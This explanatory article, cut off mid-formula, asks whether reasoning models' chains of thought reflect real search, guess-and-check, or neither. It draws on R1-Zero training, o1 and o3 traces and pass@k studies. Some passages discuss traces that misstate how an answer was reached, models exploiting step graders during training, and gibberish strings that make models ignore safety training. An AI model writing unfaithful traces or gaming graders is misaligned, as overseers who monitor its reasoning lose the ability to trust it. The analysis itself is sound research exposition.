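# Do reasoning models search or take shortcuts? What their reasoning traces can show

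## How reasoning models are trained and what a trace is

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text before it answers. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or the reasoning trace. On a hard mathematics problem it can run to many thousands of words, and much of it looks like a person's rough working, with ideas, calculations, interruptions such as "wait", and checks with small numbers.

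Researchers disagree about what a reasoning trace is. Some see it as the record of a real search for a solution, others see a loop of guesses and checks, and others think the words contribute little to the answer, whatever they appear to describe. The dispute matters to anyone who reads a trace to learn why a model gave its answer. How much they can learn from it depends on how the model came to write it.

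### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This loop produces both the trace and the answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write it as a recursion in which every output becomes part of the next input.

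Each run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but when each step needs the result of the previous one, a single run can complete only about as many steps as there are layers. Iterated squaring is an example. The model must square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, square that remainder, and so on a thousand times. There is no known general shortcut, so a network with a few dozen layers runs out of layers before it finishes. If the model writes down each intermediate result, the next run can read it as input and start from the first layer with that step already done.

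Li and colleagues made this precise for the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Without intermediate steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that very shallow circuits can solve in parallel. With T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, provided its internal vectors grow slowly with the length of the input. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model is still limited to AC⁰. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which is easy to compute in parallel, needed few layers. On iterated squaring, composing permutations and evaluating a circuit, models without written steps needed a very large number of layers or failed, while models that wrote their steps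 succeeded with few layers.

Later work supports this. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, reports that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps improved results on benchmarks that need sequential computation, but not on those that parallel computation can handle. It connects this finding to an earlier measurement of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model, whose pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain.

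These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, not what a trained model does with its tokens. The proofs typically use the written tokens to track a simulated machine's state and the contents of its tape, and those tokens need not mean anything to a human reader. The extra computation is a good reason for a model to write a trace, but it doesn't imply that the trace will read as an explanation.

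### o1, DeepSeek-R1 and o3

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) traces it to a May 2022 paper, which introduced the trick of adding "think step by step" to a question to get better answers. OpenAI then trained o1, released in preview on 12 September 2024, to reason this way. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved on average 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model, GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on the trace. OpenAI described the training only in general terms and showed users a summary instead of the raw trace, which is the text exactly as the model produced it.

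In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Anyone could download its weights (the numbers that define the model) and read its traces in full. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described the training in detail and reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME. OpenAI announced o3, the direct successor to o1, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025.

By December 2026 all three had successors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's frontier model. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives its score on a general index as 62, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. DeepSeek (2025), a release page with a regularly updated index, lists V4-Pro (August 2026) and V4.1-Flash-1017 (October 2026) among R1's successors. R1 remains useful to researchers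 because they can run it, alter its traces and take measurements inside it. Results from such models may not carry over to newer ones. Every researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* accepted this limit for findings that models fail.

### Rewarding the answer

The clearest example of the training method is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek built while developing R1. Guo and colleagues started from a base model that had learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. They gave it no worked examples of how to reason and trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

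At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 complete outputs for each, every one a trace followed by an answer. On a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known solution. The update then depended on how each output had done against the other attempts at its question:

advantage of output i = (reward of output i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

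Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the 4 correct outputs and lowers it for those in the other 12. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, no reward differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million outputs. Its average AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer. Researchers disagree about whether it had learned to search.

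Write q for the question, z for the trace, a for the answer the model gives and c for the correct one. The objective is then an expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ r(a, c) ], with r = 1 if a = c and r = 0 otherwise

The expectation runs over questions from the training set and over the pairs (z, a) that the model, with weights θ, writes in response. The trace z does not appear inside r. For a single question the objective reduces to a sum over traces:

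J(θ) = Σ P(z, c | q; θ), summed over all traces z

This is the total probability of every trace z that ends in the correct answer. Such a trace could be a proof, a lucky guess, a page with two errors that cancel, or a string of symbols that nobody can read. The formula has no term for whether z is true, valid or legible.

Training still affects the trace indirectly. If careful steps make a right answer more likely, they appear more often in rewarded outputs, and training reinforces them. A remark that doesn't affect the answer appears about equally often in right and wrong outputs, so over many samples training makes it neither more nor less likely. It can stay in the trace indefinitely, since R1-Zero's reward had no penalty for length. If a shortcut (any route to the answer that skips the reasoning the problem was meant to require) succeeds as often as a derivation, the reward doesn't favor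 the derivation.

R1-Zero's training also included a format reward, which had the same weight as the accuracy reward and checked only that the model had put its reasoning between the proper markers. A penalty kept the model from drifting too fast from a reference copy of itself. That copy descended from a model trained on human writing, which partly explains why the traces began as recognisable prose. They became hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through.

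DeepSeek took separate steps to make the traces readable when it built R1. Guo and colleagues first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning, they added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that belonged to the intended language. This reward made the traces easier to read and slightly lowered performance, but it did not measure whether the steps were sound. The team chose not to train a second model to grade the steps in reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale training.

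William Merrill of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees a meaningful chain of thought. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning gives a model any incentive to report its own workings. Even if the training objective doesn't guarantee meaningful and accurate traces, a model might still write them because they help it reach right answers. Only evidence about actual models can settle how often it does.

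### A circle cut by chords

A small problem illustrates the difficulty. Suppose n points on a circle are in general position, meaning that when every pair is joined by a chord, no three chords cross at the same point inside the circle. How many regions do the chords divide the inside of the circle into?

For n = 1 to 6, the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31, so they double up to n = 5 but not at n = 6. The correct formula is C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

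Imagine three traces for this problem. The derivation trace goes:

> We start with 1 region and draw the chords one by one. Each new chord adds 1 region, plus 1 for every chord it crosses, so the total is 1 + chords + crossings. Each pair of points fixes one chord, so there are C(n,2) chords. Each set of four points fixes exactly one crossing, so there are C(n,4) crossings. The total is therefore C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1.

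The guess trace is shorter:

> Small cases: 1, 2, 4, 8. It doubles every time, so the formula is 2^(n−1).

In the recall trace, the model has met the problem in its training data and has the number before it writes anything. For n = 6:

> It should be 31. Start with 1 region and draw the chords one by one. There are 15 chords and 15 crossings. 1 + 15 + 15 = 31, as expected.

At n = 5 all three give 16, so a training program that grades only the answer would reward them equally and strengthen the unproved doubling rule as much as the derivation. At n = 6 the doubling rule gives 32 and gets no reward, while the other two give 31. The true count is the sum of the first five entries in row n−1 of Pascal's triangle, while the doubling rule's 2^(n−1) is the sum of the whole row. The two sums are equal up to n = 5 because the row has no more than five entries. At n = 6 the row has a sixth entry,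 a 1, so the doubling rule's answer is one too high.

A harder case therefore reveals the guess, but it does not show whether a model derived a correct answer or recalled it. Few texts would mention that 40 points give 92,171 regions, so a model is unlikely to have memorized that number, but it may well have memorized the formula.

### Four questions about a trace

People who ask whether a trace is "real reasoning" may have any of four questions in mind. Can a person read it? Are its steps valid? Do they cause the answer? Do they report what happened inside the model? In the invented traces the answers are known, because the description of each trace fixes them:

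| | Derivation trace | Guess trace | Recall trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at n = 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Answer at n = 6 | 31 | 32 | 31 |
| Can a person read it? | yes | yes | yes |
| Are its steps valid? | yes | no | yes |
| Do its steps cause the answer? | yes | yes | no |
| Does it report what happened inside? | yes | yes | not if it omits "It should be 31" |

Legibility is the easiest property of a trace to check, because someone only has to read it. A trace that switches between English and Chinese may be hard to follow for someone who knows only one of the languages, even if it contains a correct proof.

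Whether a trace is valid is a mathematical question, so an expert can mark it as she would a student's paper, without knowing anything about the model. The guess trace is invalid even at n = 5, where its answer is right, because four cases do not establish a rule.

Finding out whether a step in a trace affects the answer takes an experiment, because even careful reading can't reveal it. The experimenter deletes the step or changes a number in it, then checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the step is load-bearing. A step that can be removed with almost no effect is decorative. The whole derivation in the recall trace is decorative, so the model may still answer 31 if someone changes the 15 crossings to 14.

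Faithfulness, the degree to which the trace accurately describes the computation that produced the answer, is the hardest to establish. The guess trace is invalid but faithful, because the model did extrapolate from four cases, as the text shows. In the recall trace, only the opening words show that the answer came from memory. Without them, it could match the derivation trace line for line.

Faithfulness also differs from causation. Suppose a model writes "by symmetry there are 15 crossings" when it has simply remembered the 15, and then uses that number in its sum. The step affects the answer, since a different number would give a different total, but "by symmetry" is a false account of where the number came from. OpenAI's case for monitoring o1 through its chain of thought was conditional on two of the four properties ("Assuming it is faithful and legible"), and the training objective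 guarantees neither.

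## The case for learned search and the case for guess-and-check

A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't determine how a model learns to reach that answer in its trace. The model may learn strategic search, choosing among approaches, dropping one when it finds a reason to, and using what it learned in the next attempt. Or it may learn guess-and-check, proposing answers or steps and testing each until one seems acceptable, without deriving it. A model doing either would produce long traces full of false starts and score better with more time. Soon after o1's release, when OpenAI had published only a handful of its traces, researchers began arguing about which one it had learned.

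### How o1 might have worked

OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained o1, so outsiders tried to infer the method from its announcement. In *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of lecture slides from late 2024, Rush and Ritter named four possible methods, which they called "suspects". They drew on published research, conversations with experts and rumors from social media.

The simplest candidate is a training method called guess and check. The model writes many traces for a problem, a program keeps those that end in the right answer, and training makes the kept traces more likely. This had worked in earlier research, but Rush and Ritter knew of no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or to correct itself.

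With process rewards, a second model scores each step of the trace. To train this scorer without human graders, developers can have the reasoning model complete a partial trace many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. The scorer then guides the reasoning model as it writes. Rush and Ritter considered this kind of guidance effective but doubted that it was enough for planning.

Another suspect is search in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and shogi by playing against itself. Applied to language, the method builds a tree of partial traces. From a promising partial trace it samples about five possible next steps, continues one of them to an answer, and records whether the answer was right. To decide where to look next, it gives every partial trace a score:

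score = w/N + α √(ln M / N)

N is the number of times the search has tried this partial trace, w is the number of those tries that succeeded, M is the number of times it has tried the trace one step shorter, and α is a constant. The term w/N favors partial traces that have worked, and the other term favors those the search has rarely tried. AlphaZero famously succeeded with this method, but keeping many unfinished traces open takes a lot of computation, and comments from OpenAI suggested that it was not using this method.

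The last candidate explanation is learning to correct. Developers collect traces in which a failed attempt comes before a successful one and train the model on the whole text, including the mistakes. They can also run a tree search, write out its steps as one sequence, including the dead ends, and train on that. The model learns to write the dead ends and recoveries itself, so it needs no separate search program. Rush and Ritter warned that the training is complex and that a model may learn to ignore the failed attempt.

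Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued both for and against search. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, written shortly after the model's release, he guessed that o1 generated several candidates for each reasoning step, rated them, and continued from the best. Part of his evidence was the price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, which Lambert thought was no bigger than GPT-4o, and search would explain the extra computation that this high price implied. OpenAI's plot of accuracy against computing time also suggested that the company could adjust how much computation o1 used, for example by changing the number of candidates per step. Finally, the model went back on earlier steps in the sample traces, which Lambert thought a language model could hardly do unless something was grading its work.

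By December 2024, Lambert had made the opposite case in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). He argued that o1 writes one long chain of thought, shaped by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this account, search happens only during training, when the algorithm samples different traces and reinforces the successful ones. Lambert showed that OpenAI could have produced its plot without directly controlling how long o1 reasoned. The company could have sampled many outputs for each problem, sorted them by length, and plotted the accuracy of each group. He had also seen the telltale phrases appear without any search program. When his team trained Tulu 3, an open model, on outcome rewards for longer than was useful, it began to write "wait, let me check that" several times in one trace.

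A month later, DeepSeek's report on R1 showed that the simpler recipe could work, since R1-Zero had made its gains without tree search. Guo and colleagues had also tried tree search, which they listed among their unsuccessful attempts. They had the model divide its reasoning into marked steps and trained a value model to estimate how promising each partial answer was. But a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game. When the team capped the number of branches at each point, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions, and a reliable value model proved hard to train. R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to write long traces with backtracking without a search program, and any search it does happens within a single stream of text. This doesn't reveal how OpenAI built o1.

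### Chollet's reading of o3

OpenAI's next model, o3, revived the search hypothesis. François Chollet created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of colored grids. Earlier GPT models had done poorly on them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

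Chollet concluded that o3 had gained an ability that language models had lacked. The blog post *Merry Christmas from OpenAI* quotes him describing it as "natural language program search and execution within token space". A program here is a list of instructions in words, such as "find the largest shape, reflect it, color it blue". Language models already know many such operations. In Chollet's view, a new puzzle requires a new combination of them, and o3 finds one by searching over possible chains of thought, each describing a different set of steps.

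This was an inference from scores, and OpenAI later confirmed that the tested version was not the o3 it released. The extra computation also has a simpler explanation, which is that the cheaper run used 6 traces per puzzle and the expensive one used 1,024. If the system then returned the most common answer, the higher score shows that many attempts work better than a few, but it doesn't show what happens inside any one attempt.

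In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) later named the "refinement loop" as the defining theme of that year's competition. In such a loop, a system repeatedly revises a program for one puzzle to improve it. This combines features of both views, since the system tests each version as a guesser would but also builds on the previous one.

### Traces that change course

The most direct evidence for learned search comes from the models' reasoning traces. When OpenAI announced o1, it claimed that reinforcement learning had taught the model to recognize its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try a different approach when the current one fails. The sample traces published with the announcement appear to show all three behaviors.

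In one of them, o1 has to break a cipher. Each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet, so "my" (letters 13 and 25) becomes S (letter 19). o1 lists options, starting with a direct mapping from letters to letters, and abandons those that don't fit before it finds the averaging rule. The last word of the cipher has 20 letters and decodes to STRAWBERRY, but o1 miscounts them as 22, has trouble with the repeated x's near the end, and tries several workarounds before it succeeds. Readers at the time found this striking because earlier GPT models had rarely recovered from their own errors.

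A sample trace on polynomials comes closer to strategic search. The model multiplies out an expression, writes that the result may not help without knowing specific terms, and switches to polynomials whose form is already known. Its stated reason for dropping the first approach points to what it tries next.

Such turns are a small part of the text. GAIR-NLP's *What does O1’s Thought Look Like?* counted words in the published traces and found 14 uses of "Wait", 7 of "Alternatively" and 48 of "Therefore" in the mathematics sample, which had 18,751 tokens in 521 lines. OpenAI chose which traces to publish, so they show what o1 could do but not how often it did it.

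Guo and colleagues reported a similar moment in the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. An intermediate version was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x for x. It squared both sides, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "wait" several times, called this an "aha moment" and started over. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its approach without being taught how. But the new attempt also begins by squaring both sides, and the published excerpt gives no reason for the restart. The excerpt shows backtracking, but it doesn't show that the model had learned anything from the abandoned attempt.

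In early 2025, Elliot Glazer had the traces from OpenAI's best run of o3-mini on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with answers that a program can check. Glazer was the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark. He wrote in an online comment that the traces were extremely long, and that they contained an internal dialogue in which the model did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and backtracked until it found a path to a solution it was confident in. Epoch later asked mathematicians to assess the traces.

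Glazer's remark gives some support to learned search, because the model was finding real errors and acting on them. But a guess-and-check loop also ends when the model is confident.

### Four behaviors and a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether search-like behavior affects how much a model can learn. They trained two small open models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

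To look for the cause, the researchers had another language model count four behaviors in the outputs:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the given numbers

Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. The team then fine-tuned Llama on example traces that contained the behaviors and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama did as well as Qwen or better. When the examples were just as long but filled with placeholder tokens, Llama's score stayed at roughly 30 to 35%, so extra length did not explain the gain. Examples that showed the behaviors but reached wrong solutions worked as well as examples with correct solutions.

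A further test replaced the Countdown examples with ordinary mathematical writing. The team selected web pages that contained the behaviors, rewrote them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama again caught up with Qwen after reinforcement learning. A second Llama, trained on pages with little of the behavior, improved only slightly.

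These experiments are good evidence that habits such as backtracking cause a model to gain more from outcome rewards, but weaker evidence that the trained model searches strategically. When Llama started with all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking, the two that a guess-and-check loop needs, but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing evaluations such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it reached the target.

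Countdown may encourage guess-and-check. The model can check any expression with a little arithmetic, and the numbers allow a limited set of combinations, so it makes sense to go through them quickly. A research problem doesn't come with a limited set of candidates to try.

### Why outcome rewards pay for guessing

In the circle problem, guess-and-check can find a formula that works beyond the cases checked. Suppose a model proposes the doubling rule, finds that it fails at six points, and tries a polynomial instead. The fourth-degree polynomial through the first five counts gives 31 for six points and 57 for seven, and careful drawings confirm both. The polynomial also gives the right count for 40 points.

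Nothing in this trace explains why the count should follow a fourth-degree polynomial. A mathematician would give it little credit as a proof, but a program that compares final answers gives it the full reward. If a derivation takes twenty steps and the model often gets one wrong, guessing may earn the reward more often, and training will then favor it.

Problems with short numerical answers suit this method especially well. David Matolcsi, a former medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), raised the issue in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025). OpenAI had reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath when it could run Python code. Matolcsi tried the public version on Hungarian school competitions, which ask for proofs, and found it about as good as the country's best eighth-grader. It repeatedly gave the wrong answer to a grasshopper puzzle that four ninth-graders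 and an eighth-grader had solved. He suspected that many problems with numerical answers need more calculation than ideas. A contributor to FrontierMath added that the benchmark's problems varied greatly in how easy their answers were to guess.

Later models have done far better on both kinds of problem and the gap no longer exists, but Matolcsi's possible explanation for it is still relevant. He had thought that models could barely tell their own plausible but false reasoning from a good proof, and Glazer's comment about the long traces surprised him. He replied that the model might have a small signal in the right direction and amplify it by thinking the question through many times, with something like a majority vote inside its chain of thought.

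Taking a vote among a model's attempts requires no checking. Suppose 20% of the attempts give the right answer, and the wrong attempts are spread over many answers, none with more than 10%. After enough attempts the right answer will lead, even though most attempts were wrong. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answer one AIME problem 200 times. The wrong answer 1 came up 124 times and the right answer, 601, came up once, so a vote would choose 1. When the same model graded each solution repeatedly, the correct solution scored 98%, and the solutions that gave the answer 1 all scored 36% or less.

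Zhao and colleagues built a guess-and-check system this way. Gemini wrote 200 solutions to each problem and graded each up to 50 times, and a program returned the solution with the highest average score. If the leading solutions were close, Gemini compared them in pairs. On 15 AIME problems, a single attempt solved 1, a vote among the 200 solutions solved 4, and the grading system solved 8. o1-preview would solve 7, based on OpenAI's published figures. The result comes from a single run on few problems, and without shortcuts the system would have cost about $650 per problem. Still, it shows that an ordinary language model can match an early reasoning model through sampling and checking alone, so a high score is poor evidence that a model searches strategically.

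### How good the check has to be

The success of guess-and-check depends on how often the model accepts wrong candidates. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, a the share of right candidates that the check accepts, and b the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Then:

share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 10% of candidates are right and the check accepts 90% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 9 of the 10 right ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the accepted answers are wrong. If the check accepts only 1% of wrong candidates, about 91% of accepted answers are right, and the model generates about ten candidates on average for each one accepted.

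| Candidates that are right | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Average candidates before one is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 91% | 10.1 |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% | 53 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 100 |

On harder problems, where right candidates are rarer, the check must become stricter in about the same proportion. Otherwise the loop will mostly accept wrong answers that look right. Repeating a weak check can help. If half the candidates that pass the first check are right, a second independent check that accepts 90% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones would raise that share to 90%. But a model that overlooks an error once may overlook it again for the same reason, in which case the second check adds little. The calculation also treats candidates as independent, although in a trace each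 new candidate follows the text of the earlier ones.

Models of early 2025 were poor at checking solutions unless their instructions told them how. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases left over from their experiments and asked several models whether a given solution was correct. GPT-4o accepted 69% of the wrong solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77.5%, and the reasoning model o1-preview 31%. If 10% of candidates are right, the formula gives a success rate of 26% with o1-preview's check and 11% with GPT-4o's, barely above the 10% expected from picking a candidate at random.

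Those rates come from unusually deceptive solutions. On more ordinary ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better when the researchers told it to rewrite each solution as a theorem with lemmas and then look for errors. With 20 such attempts combined, it accepted 7% of wrong AIME solutions and rejected 7% of right ones, so about 60% of the answers it accepted would be right. Better instructions and reasoning training each improved the check, so a newer model may check well enough to make guess-and-check powerful. A model may also have an internal signal of correctness that it doesn't express when asked for a verdict.

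### Does training add strategies or select them?

If reasoning models have learned to search, they may have learned it from reinforcement learning or from human writing in the earlier training data. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly selects what the base model could already do. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

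An invented example shows why k matters. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1, or average success on a single attempt, has risen from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems and the trained model only one, so training has made the model more reliable but able to solve fewer problems.

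Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On every mathematics benchmark they tried, the trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

With so many attempts, a model could guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The team therefore read the traces for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found that the base model's successes were mostly not lucky guesses. It had produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for 5 of 6 on the AIME, with one unclear case left out.

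The researchers also found that, on two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own most typical answers. Unlike reinforcement learning, training a small model on traces written by a stronger one raised pass@k at every k. Yue and colleagues concluded that a stronger teacher can pass on new patterns of reasoning, while reinforcement learning, as practiced then, did not create them. They left open whether much longer training would.

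*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), one of several replies that year, tracked individual problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the total number of solvable problems did not show this because the model lost the ability to solve others. When training used only the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This weakens the claim that training never extends the range of problems a model can solve. Still, 256 failures do not prove that the base model cannot solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

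*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results by pointing out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Training could thus make new solutions reachable without teaching any new kind of step. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

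*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for several model families. In its method, a teacher guides the model on problems at the edge of its ability, and reinforcement learning then consolidates the result. Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher can extend the range of problems a model can solve, so these gains add little evidence that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

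In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) report the finding that bears most directly on search. They had a small base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Making the base model start with "Alright" alone recovered 35%. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

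So the base model can write nearly all of a good solution if something else makes a few of the choices. Supporters of the selection view can take this as confirmation. But choosing an approach and deciding when to abandon it also take only a few tokens, and those are the decisions that matter in a search. The base model needed the trained model to find the right substitutions.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position that many researchers now hold. In this view, reinforcement learning makes a model better at selecting right answers on problems where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behavior on problems near the limit of its ability. If the base model never produces a right answer, training with outcome rewards has nothing to reinforce.

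All of this is consistent with both search and guess-and-check. Yue and colleagues noticed that the base model's correct traces on hard problems were often long and reflective. A model could have learned to search from the many written accounts of how people solved problems, and reinforcement learning could have made it search more reliably. But reinforcement learning could just as well have strengthened a habit of guessing.

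### What each view predicts about traces

Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" fit both views, so a useful test has to examine what the model does after a failure. When the doubling rule fails at six points, a model that searches strategically should try to identify the cause. It might find that the rule ignores how chords cross, and start counting crossings. A model that only guesses and checks would try another formula, using the failed one only to avoid repeating it.

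If a model is guessing and checking, and each new candidate has an independent 10% chance of success, then after 30 failures it has the same 65% chance of succeeding within the next ten attempts as a model that is just starting. A model that learns from its failures should become more likely to succeed as the trace goes on. To test for this, researchers would have to compare many traces on the same problem, because across different problems the long traces come mostly from the hard ones. They would also have to allow for the fact that a simple guesser that avoids repeating itself improves a little too, as it runs out of wrong candidates.

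Editing a trace should also affect the two kinds of model differently. Deleting a failed attempt should hurt the performance of a model that was using what it learned from that attempt, but make little difference to one that was moving on to an unrelated guess. In a guess-and-check loop, the verdict on each guess matters most, so changing "this fails" to "this works" should make the model stop early and give the wrong answer.

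The two habits also lead to different mistakes. Guess-and-check produces false answers that pass the model's tests, such as a formula that fits every small case the model tried. A model that searches is more likely to fail by giving up a good line of reasoning too early or following a bad one for too long. Skill at search should carry over to problems that ask for a proof, but guess-and-check should lose much of its advantage there because no quick test can confirm the result.

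A single trace may well mix search and guess-and-check. A model could decide to count crossings for a good reason, guess a formula for their number from small cases, and test it on a larger one. The choice of method would be search and the formula would be a guess, so researchers need to apply these tests to each part of the trace separately.

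## The case that the words of the trace carry no reasoning

The search and guess-and-check accounts both depend on the assumption that the words of a trace describe what the model is doing. For example, if the trace contains a rejection of the doubling rule followed by an attempt at a polynomial, then the model itself must have rejected the rule and tried a polynomial. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, thinks this assumption is a mistake. He accepts that reasoning models work. When Quanta Magazine asked him in July 2026 about OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, he said that "we are in wondrous times". But he disagrees with the usual explanation of why the models work.

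### Mumbling to jog the memory

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that the tokens a model writes before its answer are there to help the model, and that their meaning to a human reader may be incidental. They prefer the term "intermediate tokens" because "reasoning trace" assumes that the tokens are reasoning, which researchers still have to show.

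Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some passages may match what the model computes. But models learn from human writing, so their traces would sound like a person working whether or not they matched, and a reader can't rely on the resemblance. The claim doesn't cover summaries written for users or instructions to outside tools, which the tool has to be able to interpret. The group also doesn't object to research on how the tokens help the model itself.

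Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that traces help through "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his account, the trace fills the context with text that makes it easier for the model to reach a suitable solution among the vast number of written ones it absorbed in training. He compared this to a person mumbling words to jog their memory, where related words may help but it hardly matters which ones. He also finds it implausible that a language model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving the solution, since describing the steps is harder than guessing the solution.

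The position paper puts a version of this idea in a formula. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that:

P(the model solves T when given T + A) > P(the model solves T when given T alone)

Training would then teach the model to produce a useful A for each task. A need not be readable, and the group points to gibberish strings that make models ignore their safety training when added to a prompt. It calls the proposal speculative. The inequality also holds when A is a valid proof that the model follows line by line, so the formula doesn't favor any of the three views, which differ over what A has to contain.

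### Mazes solved with another maze's trace

R1's traces run for pages in ordinary language, and no program can check whether each sentence is right. So in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), from the same group, trained small models from scratch on a task where every line of the trace has one exact meaning.

The task was to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid with walls. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell it reaches a score:

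f = g + h

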